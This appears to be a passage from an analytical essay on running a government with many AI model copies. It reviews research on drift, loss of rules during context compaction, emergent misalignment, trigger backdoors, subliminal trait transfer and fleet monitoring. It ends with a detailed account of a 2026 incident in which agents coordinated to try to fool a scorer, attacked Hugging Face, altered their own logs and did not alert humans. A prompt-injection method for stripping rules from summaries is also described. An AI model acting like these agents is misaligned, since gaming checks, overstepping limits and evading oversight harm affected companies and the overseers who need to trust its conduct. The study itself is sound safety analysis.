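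Real work lasts much longer than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions of people using coding agents. The longest panel session ran to 9,643 agent steps. At various points, they made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked it an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared its answer with the same model's answer after an equally long stretch of meaningless text. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the meaningless text, on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like behaviour.

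The change usually appeared early and did not keep growing. Summarising the context did not undo it, and the average score gap changed by only 0.03 across 169 summaries. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual style in nearly all the models, although other reminders seemed to work about as well. The size of the effect is uncertain because five AI judges who marked the answers from the full set of sessions disagreed even about whether the average change was positive or negative. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

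Ding and colleagues claim only to have measured a manner of responding, and a copy that starts to say it prefers Python has not turned against the centre. The early onset is still awkward for a centre that relies on resets. A copy might acquire most of this kind of drift within its first hours, in which case weekly resets would do little to reduce it.

Copies that mostly talk to one another may also need watching. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

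### Rules that vanish from the summary

An agent can also break a rule because the software dropped the rule when it summarised the context, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, let them work until the software compacted the context, and then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 did so in 59%, and GLM-5.1 never did.

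Whether the models followed the rule depended on the summary they worked from. They never broke the rule when an AI judge found that it had survived in the summary, and they broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. On the five tasks with local rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summary and 53% of the time when it worked from one by DeepSeek. Chen made the summaries short on purpose, and longer ones kept more rules.

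Violations rose by 50 points for arbitrary company policies, such as bans on emailing outsiders or spending more than $100, but by only 6 points for norms that training had already taught, such as not revealing personal data. If a copy governing a province lost the local law from its context, it would still behave decently by general standards, so a supervisor who tested it on general ethics might notice nothing wrong.

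An AI agent can lose more of its safety rules each time it compacts, or summarizes, its context. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one compaction and 10% after five, even when instructed to preserve them. Each compaction after the first lost, on average, about a third of the remaining rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that ordinary performance tests can miss this loss because an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but can't recover a rule that existed only in its context.

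An outsider can cause the loss deliberately. In some of Chen's runs, the agent read a document containing an instruction to leave the rule out of the summary. One model completely resisted the standard version of this attack but broke the rule in 65% of runs after the attacker refined the wording. Anyone who can submit a petition could try this on a copy that reads petitions.

The basic repair is to put the rule back into the context after every compaction. When Chen had the software do this, it took about 47 tokens and brought violations down to zero in the main tests. At that length, 2,000 provincial rules would take up 94,000 tokens, nearly a tenth of a million-token context.

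### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing a model's weights for one task can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, including what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to the main set of questions were harmful or hostile to humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

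In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and it seems to have mattered that the answers deceived the user. In another version, the training answers were insecure only if the request contained a trigger phrase. That model behaved normally until the phrase appeared, so it would have passed a test without the phrase.

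Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that such training strengthened an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. This is encouraging for a centre that knows which copy has gone wrong, but tests could still miss misbehaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

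Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well and clearly avoided the damage. If the original weights partly determine where the damage appears, copies that learn similar bad habits in different provinces may go wrong in similar ways.

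Suppose the port copy passes on inflated cargo figures for a week because correcting them would delay food shipments, and the centre then trains the copy on those records to teach it about shipping. The copy may also learn to be the kind of official who hides things, even in matters unrelated to the port. The classroom control suggests that labelling the records clearly, for example with a note on why the copy accepted the figures and whom it told, might reduce this risk, but nobody has tested this on records of government work.

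Even entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, according to earlier evidence cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). One response is to select training examples by how much they change the model's weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that training on examples that changed the weights by a moderate amount left a model's safety about as robust as before.

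### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copies could also change one another by training on each other's output. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered one way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes acquires the obsession. In one of the original experiments, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%, after training on numbers from an owl-obsessed teacher.

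Misalignment can pass from teacher to student the same way. For the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the researchers made a misaligned teacher by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code. They removed every answer from the teacher that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned.

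The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely related weights. Suppose they start with the same weights and the teacher's then change by a small amount *d*. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of each weight on the output. A small training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this direction and *d* is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, the step moves the student towards the teacher's change, or at least not against it. If the two had started with different weights, the difference in output would no longer come from *d* alone, and the argument would fail.

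Copies of one AI meet this condition almost by definition. If the inland copy came to resent the coast and the centre trained the other copies on the inland copy's crop forecasts, they might pick up some of the resentment even though the forecasts never mentioned the coast. Checking the forecasts for hostile content would not help. In the experiment with cats, the trait came from the teacher's instructions, so drift in one copy's context can become a change in another copy's weights. Resetting the first copy would not undo that change in the second.

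Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those. Other researchers had found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and two small open models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so the GPT models may have been trained with LoRA too. Even if the effect occurs only with LoRA, the centre would have a problem, because LoRA is the obvious way to store many separately trained copies.

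### Copies that go on learning

A centre could avoid these risks by never training its copies on their work, but the copies would then have to keep everything new in their contexts or in files. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for continual learning, which updates an agent's weights while it is in use. On an adversarial task, the updated agent applied lessons to new situations better than an agent that kept its experience in context, and it forgot less.

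The best training method depends on what a model has to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods under the same conditions. Those that train a model to reproduce the answers of a better-informed version of itself built up knowledge steadily but had difficulty replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, handled changed facts best but was sensitive to errors in the reward. A governing copy would need to replace old facts every time a law changed, and its rewards would often be unreliable, since nobody can tell within a week whether a water policy was wise.

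Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, looked for a part of the model that could absorb new knowledge without disturbing the rest. He taught seven tasks in a row to a model with a memory table alongside its main network. When he updated only the table, the model's internal activity shifted by 25% after the first task, then stayed there. With two versions of LoRA, the shift kept growing. How much the model forgot depended mainly on how far its activity had shifted on the tasks it had already learned (rank correlation 0.85).

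This is promising for a government because the centre could leave the main network exactly as its testers approved it and inspect or erase the table separately. But behaviour can still change when internal activity is stable. The table could hold a false record of who owns a well, for example, and stored tasks can interfere with one another.

Every change to the weights also creates administrative work. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that test results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular file of weights. If 10,000 regional copies retrained every week, the centre would have 10,000 new untested files each week.

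### Looking for drift inside the model

The centre could examine its copies' internal activity, which most people who test AI systems today cannot do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* distinguishes two ways to find out whether a model's tendencies have changed. Examining its internal activity is sensitive but requires access that outside testers of closed models lack. The other way is to ask the model questions and have another AI judge the answers. The paper adapts a method for checking whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse, and first measures how much of an apparent difference is just noise. Two samples from an unchanged model should then show no difference, and in the paper's test they showed none.

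A centre that ran its own copies could use both methods. But an internal reading is useful only if we know how it relates to behaviour, and when Ding and colleagues pushed a model's activity along one candidate direction, they could not reproduce the drift they had measured. A reading on the Assistant Axis also depends so much on the latest message that the centre would have to compare copies on the same text.

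Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10 million copies have drifted dangerously, and a daily check catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,090 copies, but only 90 of them would have drifted dangerously. The centre could reset every flagged copy if resets cause little disruption.

### What a weekly reset costs

Suppose the inland copy applies the province's water law, and the centre resets it every Sunday night. The reset clears any drift and hostile instructions from the context, along with what the copy has learned about the law. The new copy can read the statutes from a file on Monday, but it won't know the 100 or so smaller points the old copy picked up during the week, such as which judge accepts oral agreements and which villages share a well by custom.

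The copy could leave notes for its successor. If a share *r* of what it knows survives each weekly reset and it learns 100 new points a week, the total just before each reset settles at 100/(1 − *r*). A slant in the notes, such as a growing suspicion of one village, builds up by the same factor, 1/(1 − *r*), if the same share of it survives.

| Share that survives each reset | Points known before a reset | Accumulated slant |
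|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 week's worth |
| 53% | about 213 | 2.1 weeks' worth |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 weeks' worth |

The middle row is only an illustration, and uses the share of safety rules that survived one compaction in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*. On these assumptions, better notes do not improve the balance between knowledge and slant, so the centre has to find a way to pass on the law without the copy's opinions.

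Published judgments would help because the courts write them, not the copy. If 80 of the 100 weekly points appear in judgments, the centre could wipe the notes and lose only the other 20. But at 500 tokens each, a year's judgments would come to about 2 million tokens, twice what a million-token context holds. The new copy would have to look them up as needed, and it may not search for a local custom it has never encountered.

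A farmer in the province who reached an agreement with the copy on Friday will expect it to hold on Monday, even if the copy has been reset since. The centre therefore needs a binding record of promises that no later copy can quietly drop.

Resetting a copy also brings back any faults in the saved state. Suppose the saved copy assumes that river water belongs to whoever owns the bank, but the province's law gives it to whoever used it first. A court corrects the running copy, and it decides the next cases properly. After the reset it makes the same mistake again, and so does every other copy in a province with a similar law. The centre could add the correction to the instructions that every new copy reads, which is quick but uses up context. Or it could retrain the saved state, which would then need a full set of tests before it could be copied again.

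## Fleets of AI agents working under a lead agent

AI companies already run systems in which one copy of a model directs others. This lead agent divides a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. The other copies, called subagents, usually exist only for that task, much like the short-lived workers in Shulman's proposal.

### One task, from plan to report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions by searching the web and a user's files. In one example, the task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

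The lead agent thinks through the question, writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents and sends each one a written assignment that covers what to find, how to report it, which tools and sources to use, and where the task ends.

Each subagent has its own context. It searches, judges the results, searches again and sends back a condensed answer. The lead agent combines the answers and decides whether to start more subagents or stop. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources. With the companies divided among subagents, the system found the board members, while a single agent searching for them one after another failed.

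At first Anthropic let the lead agent send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The subagents had no reason to disobey, but the instruction was ambiguous, like the order to send a third of the grain.

Early lead agents also misjudged how many subagents a task needed, and some started 50 for a simple question. Anthropic's engineers then added instructions to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

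In the 2025 system, the lead agent can't redirect the subagents once they are working, and the subagents can't consult one another. The lead agent waits for the whole batch to finish, so one slow subagent can hold up everything. Anthropic considered letting the agents run without waiting, but expected this to make it harder to keep their results consistent and stop errors from spreading.

A subagent can save a long result in a file and send the lead agent only a reference to it, which avoids the loss of detail in retelling that Williamson modelled. This works well for a table of board members. It would help less with the inland copy's reports, because the centre would still need time to read the files.

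Some of Anthropic's engineering choices would be awkward for a government that relied on resets. When an agent hits an error, the system resumes from where the error occurred, because starting again is expensive. When the engineers change the software or the instructions, they run the old and new versions side by side for a while and move work over gradually, so that agents already running don't break.

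Human testers also noticed that the early agents shared a flaw. They consistently preferred websites designed to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Additional subagents would have found more websites of the same kind. Anthropic's automated tests had missed the problem, and its engineers fixed it by adding advice on sources to the agents' instructions.

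### Whether a lead agent improves the results

On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, and a single agent allowed to use more tokens might have matched part of it.

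*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with different arrangements of teams of up to four, using matched computing budgets. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. In the central arrangement, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the independent arrangement, the agents worked separately, and the software joined their answers without comparing them.

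The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate with each kind of team, so a rise from 35% to 63% appears as +81%.

| Task | Single agent | With a lead agent | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
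| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

The lead agent helped most with financial analysis, where one subagent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied operations. Planning in Minecraft was harder to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A lead agent assigned the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

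A planetary centre could divide a survey of wells among many copies, each covering one province. But a single copy might do better at planning water releases from a chain of dams, because each decision depends on the one before.

Teams with a lead agent beat teams of independent agents on five of the six tasks, but the independent teams were easy to beat because the researchers gave them no way to catch errors. Agents that talked to one another without a leader did better than led teams on web research, office work and planning, and only slightly worse on financial analysis. Exchanging information may matter more than having a leader.

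Kim and colleagues also estimated that, by one measure, errors grow 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a lead agent. This measure uses the tokens in the record of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many tasks fail. A team's failure rate is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. A lead agent that checks results does seem to limit errors, but the 17.2-fold and 4.4-fold figures exaggerate the effect on finished work.

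In their statistical model, adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The 45% threshold is a rough guide, since a single agent solved only 34% of the command-line tasks and a lead agent still made results worse. The command-line and software repair tests used only 20 problems each.

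Coordination can make larger teams less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams of agents building applications, the number of tokens each agent used fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as they used more of them to coordinate. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, so a larger team might still finish sooner or do better work. If eight were also the most subordinates that one copy could direct, a government of 10 million copies would need eight layers below the centre.

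### How delegated work goes wrong

The best-known study of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. Their data set contains more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks for agent teams, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

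*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists types of failure among AI agents, most of which would be familiar in any office. They include repeating finished steps, acting on an unclear order without asking, withholding useful information, ignoring a colleague's input and approving a wrong answer, all of which a loyal agent could do.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, in an early version of the study, clearer roles and better orchestration did not solve the problem by themselves either. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Kim and colleagues found that more capable models got better results, so some of the 14 types of failure may now be rarer.

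Agents can introduce errors when they check each other's work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which teams had to estimate a probability. In one, a minority of agents gave up a correct view because their peers criticized it. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones answered confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, the agents drifted to the midpoint between their estimates. Three cases can't show how common these errors are, but the second would be dangerous in a government with many layers, because each layer might assume that the one below had checked the facts.

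*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the ways agents misinform one another over several rounds of discussion. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The same mistakes may also occur in successful discussions, so a centre that detected one could not conclude that the team was about to fail.

When a team fails, the centre needs to know which copy to reset. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews methods for tracing a failure to one agent and one step. For AgenTracer, for example, researchers trained a small model on records of runs in which they had planted a fault, or which they had replayed with one step changed to see whether the outcome changed. A centre that saved the state of its copies could use the same kind of replay to find the copy whose action made the difference, but it would still have to work out whether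 that copy had made an honest mistake.

In all these studies, the subagents had little to gain by disobeying. They worked on short tasks, and nobody gave them a rival goal or told them that an honest report would get them reset. The results are good evidence that copies can carry out short, well-defined assignments, though how often they succeed depends heavily on the task. But the studies provide only weak evidence about whether the inland copy would still follow the centre after a year in the province, when it had its own reasons to refuse.

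### Thirty thousand agents at once

The largest disclosed fleet is far bigger than any of these teams. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, Reuters). The figure counts all the agents at work, so it doesn't show that one lead agent can direct 30,000 others. People were still in charge. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a human supervised.

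Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how the company monitors these agents. An automatic monitor screens every action before it happens. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. A second system looks for trouble afterwards, including patterns that develop slowly across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

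These numbers show that a company can screen every action of a fleet this size. They don't measure how often the agents misbehaved, because some blocks may have been false alarms and nobody can count the harmful actions that the monitor missed. If the monitor is a Claude model too, it may share some of the agents' blind spots.

At the same rates, a government of 10 million copies would produce about 230,000 blocked actions a day and send about 17,000 cases a week to human reviewers. A human state could employ enough people to review them. An AI that governed alone would have to use its own copies as reviewers, so the honesty of its inspectors would matter more.

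All these figures come from Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises to have independent evaluators work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and monitor such figures.

### Whose orders a copy should follow

Developers have written down whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, covers the company's general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it. The constitution lists three kinds of "principals", the parties whose instructions count: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users.

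In the January 2026 text, an agent's authority depends on its role in the conversation. A lead agent acts as an operator or user for its subagents, so they should normally carry out its assignments. Instructions from an agent that isn't a principal count only as information, even if that agent is a copy of the same model.

The same goes for approvals that an agent relays but has no power to grant. If the port copy writes that the centre has approved a shipment of grain, the inland copy knows only that the port copy said so. It should check that the approval is real before doing anything harmful or irreversible. Under this rule, An Lushan's officers would have had to check the forged edict he showed them before acting on it.

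Under the constitution, Claude does not have to obey a lead agent in everything. If the agents around it, including its own copies, drift towards something harmful, Claude should refuse to go along and should tell a human if it can. It must also never help anyone seize illegitimate control over society. Copies that followed these rules could staff a ministry under human direction, but they would refuse to serve an AI that had taken power illegitimately.

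OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. In the 2025 versions, text that reaches the model through a tool, a quotation or an attached file has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it some. If a subagent's report arrives as the output of a tool, any orders hidden in it should therefore have no force by default. In principle, this stops the centre from obeying orders in a hostile petition that one of its copies has read and passed on.

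The constitution tells Claude to evaluate and monitor other models as instructed, including its copies and successors, without special leniency. The Model Spec has a more general rule against models pursuing goals of their own, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown.

A written rule is evidence of what a company wants, but models don't always follow it, as Potter's team found in its peer-preservation tests. The Claude models in those tests came out before Anthropic published the constitution, so newer ones may do better. The constitution lets Claude decline a task openly, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did, but forbids it from secretly giving a false grade.

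## The July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents organised themselves

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents began to divide up work, give one another orders and settle disputes. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI had tried to run each one in isolation. The fullest account of how they organised themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

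### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

Many of the tasks have no solution. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and OpenAI reports that none of its models has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some noticed traces of other agents in a store of software packages that they all used, and on the evening of 8 July one left a message there asking for help. One of the agents that posted there wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three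 hours after the request for help, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and private data. About a hundred agents also altered the records of their own actions in small tests.

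The never-solved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. So copies with the same weights behaved differently depending on the task they were given, much as the port copy and the inland copy would.

The agents also shared a mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They based this on the published paper about the test. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so any of them could have passed by handing in the flag. Hundreds of agents instead spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting the error.

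### The handover to an "exact duplicate"

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined the board. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and it asked for the founder's notes. The founder called it an "exact duplicate" and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects for it, because the newcomer could continue the work for longer. The newcomer took a similar name and, in its reasoning, called the founder its predecessor.

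"Exact duplicate" meant an agent with the same task. Nearly all the agents on the board had the same weights, so weights would not have distinguished the newcomer from the others. The founder chose the newcomer as its successor based on its task and remaining budget, rather than treating it as a rival or ignoring it. The founder kept running for some time after it handed over the work.

The successor soon decided to delegate. It had issued 31 assignments by about one o'clock that afternoon and eventually issued hundreds. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. These shares are rough because they compare counts from two ways of classifying messages.

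Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, or roughly 200 to 570 of the 1,200 agents. Even at the low end, subdelegation let one copy reach far more agents than it wrote to directly.

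The hierarchy was loose. About nine in ten assignments came from agents below the top, and the largest joint project did not start at the top either. The founder first suggested looking for Hugging Face login details on 9 July, but another agent found some the next day and used them to find a way in early on 11 July. A third agent then posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing, and new coordinators divided the attack into what the agents called lanes. The successor sent a few assignments of its own, got nothing useful back and seems to have stopped pursuing the project.

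Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a question from July about whether a "top-level agent" knew of the hacking, or whether its subagents' values had drifted from its own. The question fits the kind of fleet companies normally run, in which a lead agent starts the others. In this incident, no agent had started the others or had official authority over them. Under the 2025 Model Spec's rule on text that arrives through a tool, an agent that found an assignment on the board had no duty to carry it out.

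### Rules for shared work

Agents working on the same files soon got in one another's way, so they developed a few conventions to prevent this. An "owner" was responsible for a file or a project. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal.

In one case the rules worked well. A team kept a shared file that only its owner, agent B, was allowed to write. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy and tested it, but hesitated to replace the file, writing in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and restored the file when none came. B later returned, thanked D and took charge of the file again.

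The same problem arises when an official with sole command of a dam stops responding. The team had no lease with an expiry date, so D relied on precedent and a public warning instead. This worked partly because B accepted what D had done. If B had returned with a different version and insisted on it, the countdown would not have settled who was in charge.

The same conventions failed elsewhere. One agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None answered in time, and the agent went ahead. Another agent found that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD, called whoever did it reckless or malicious, and rushed to change the files back and post a VETO. Some agents that were still observing a HOLD noted that many others were ignoring it.

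The agents also spread bad forecasts. The test's software occasionally reset an agent's environment to an earlier state, and the agents tried to predict the next reset. One agent inferred from the gap between two waves of resets that another was coming and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the wave did not arrive when predicted. In a separate case, other agents quickly refuted a similar prediction, so agents on the board could correct some errors when new evidence came in every few hours, though the belief about the scorer was harder to test.

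Some customs arose more than once. On the evening of 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and this time the custom spread. METR also noticed that agents understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, and suggests that being instances of the same or similar models on similar tasks may have helped. This likeness gives copies an advantage over human strangers, but it can also lead them all to misread a paper in the same way.

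### Impersonation and signed messages

Anyone could post on the board under any name. Early on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action it hadn't intended. A different agent worried that somebody might do this on purpose.

One of the main coordinators that day then published a cryptographic key and said it would sign its future go-ahead orders. Others could use the key to check that a message came from whoever had published the key. Within about two and a half hours of the first key, 19 agents had published keys, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages.

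Signatures were enough for the loyal generals in Lamport's problem, but those generals started out knowing whose signature was whose. On the board, a key was tied to a name only by its owner's initial claim to that name. A signature could therefore show that two orders came from the same agent, but not that the agent had a right to give them. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so the signature gave it no protection.

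### Risking one's own task for the group

Agents could answer some questions about the scorer only by spoiling their own tasks. The successor assigned agents with plenty of budget as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer.

In one such experiment, on the morning of 9 July, an agent had tried an action that might crash it permanently and promised to report back. It never reported back. Over the next ten minutes the other agents grew alarmed, then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

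Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds", and asked it to honour its commitment. The agent had earlier written, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It now noted feeling that it shouldn't throw away its remaining budget, weighed this against fairness and the benefit to others, and seems to have decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did.

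The volunteers often sacrificed little by their own estimates, although this looks like the devotion that Shulman hoped to find in his superorganisms. Many had already seen the flag for their task and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. An agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of passing gives up only 0.02 expected passes by abandoning its task, while a result that raises the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each gains the group one expected pass. An agent would need to care only a little about the others to make that trade. Every run was also going to end once the agent handed in its answer, so the volunteers gave up a score and some running time, not the chance to continue indefinitely.

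An agent that thought it still had something to lose could decide differently. The agent that had invented one of these experiments prepared to run it on itself as its deadline approached. It estimated the risk to its task at more than 10%, decided the extra information wasn't worth that risk, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. But another agent, which had a very large budget left, agreed to end its run early after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero.

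The investigators saw no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and only a few explicit trades. Most agents shared what they found even when it didn't help with their own task. But their interests were similar, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. We can therefore learn little from the board about how copies would behave when they want something only one of them can have, such as a spare server.

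### Why agents joined the attack, and why a few refused

Obedience explains only part of the attack. The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
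| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of them expected the attack to help with their own problem, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, but if they are roughly right, the coordinators mostly directed agents that already wanted to attack. OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as a search for solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks learning about the scorer mattered more.

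Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent refused, calling the work malicious. Another kept attacking but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

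The clearest case of restraint came through the board's own rules. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access. It worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first one obeyed. The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face login details and the first way in, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person by email even while it was helping to break into a company.

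No agent told a human, and in all the records the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the board, as if it were the proper authority. For example, one agent saw a secret key exposed in a log and called on the other agents to contain the leak. Unlike the models in the peer-preservation tests, which covered up for a colleague that faced shutdown, these agents mostly failed to think of the people in charge and seldom reasoned about hiding from them.

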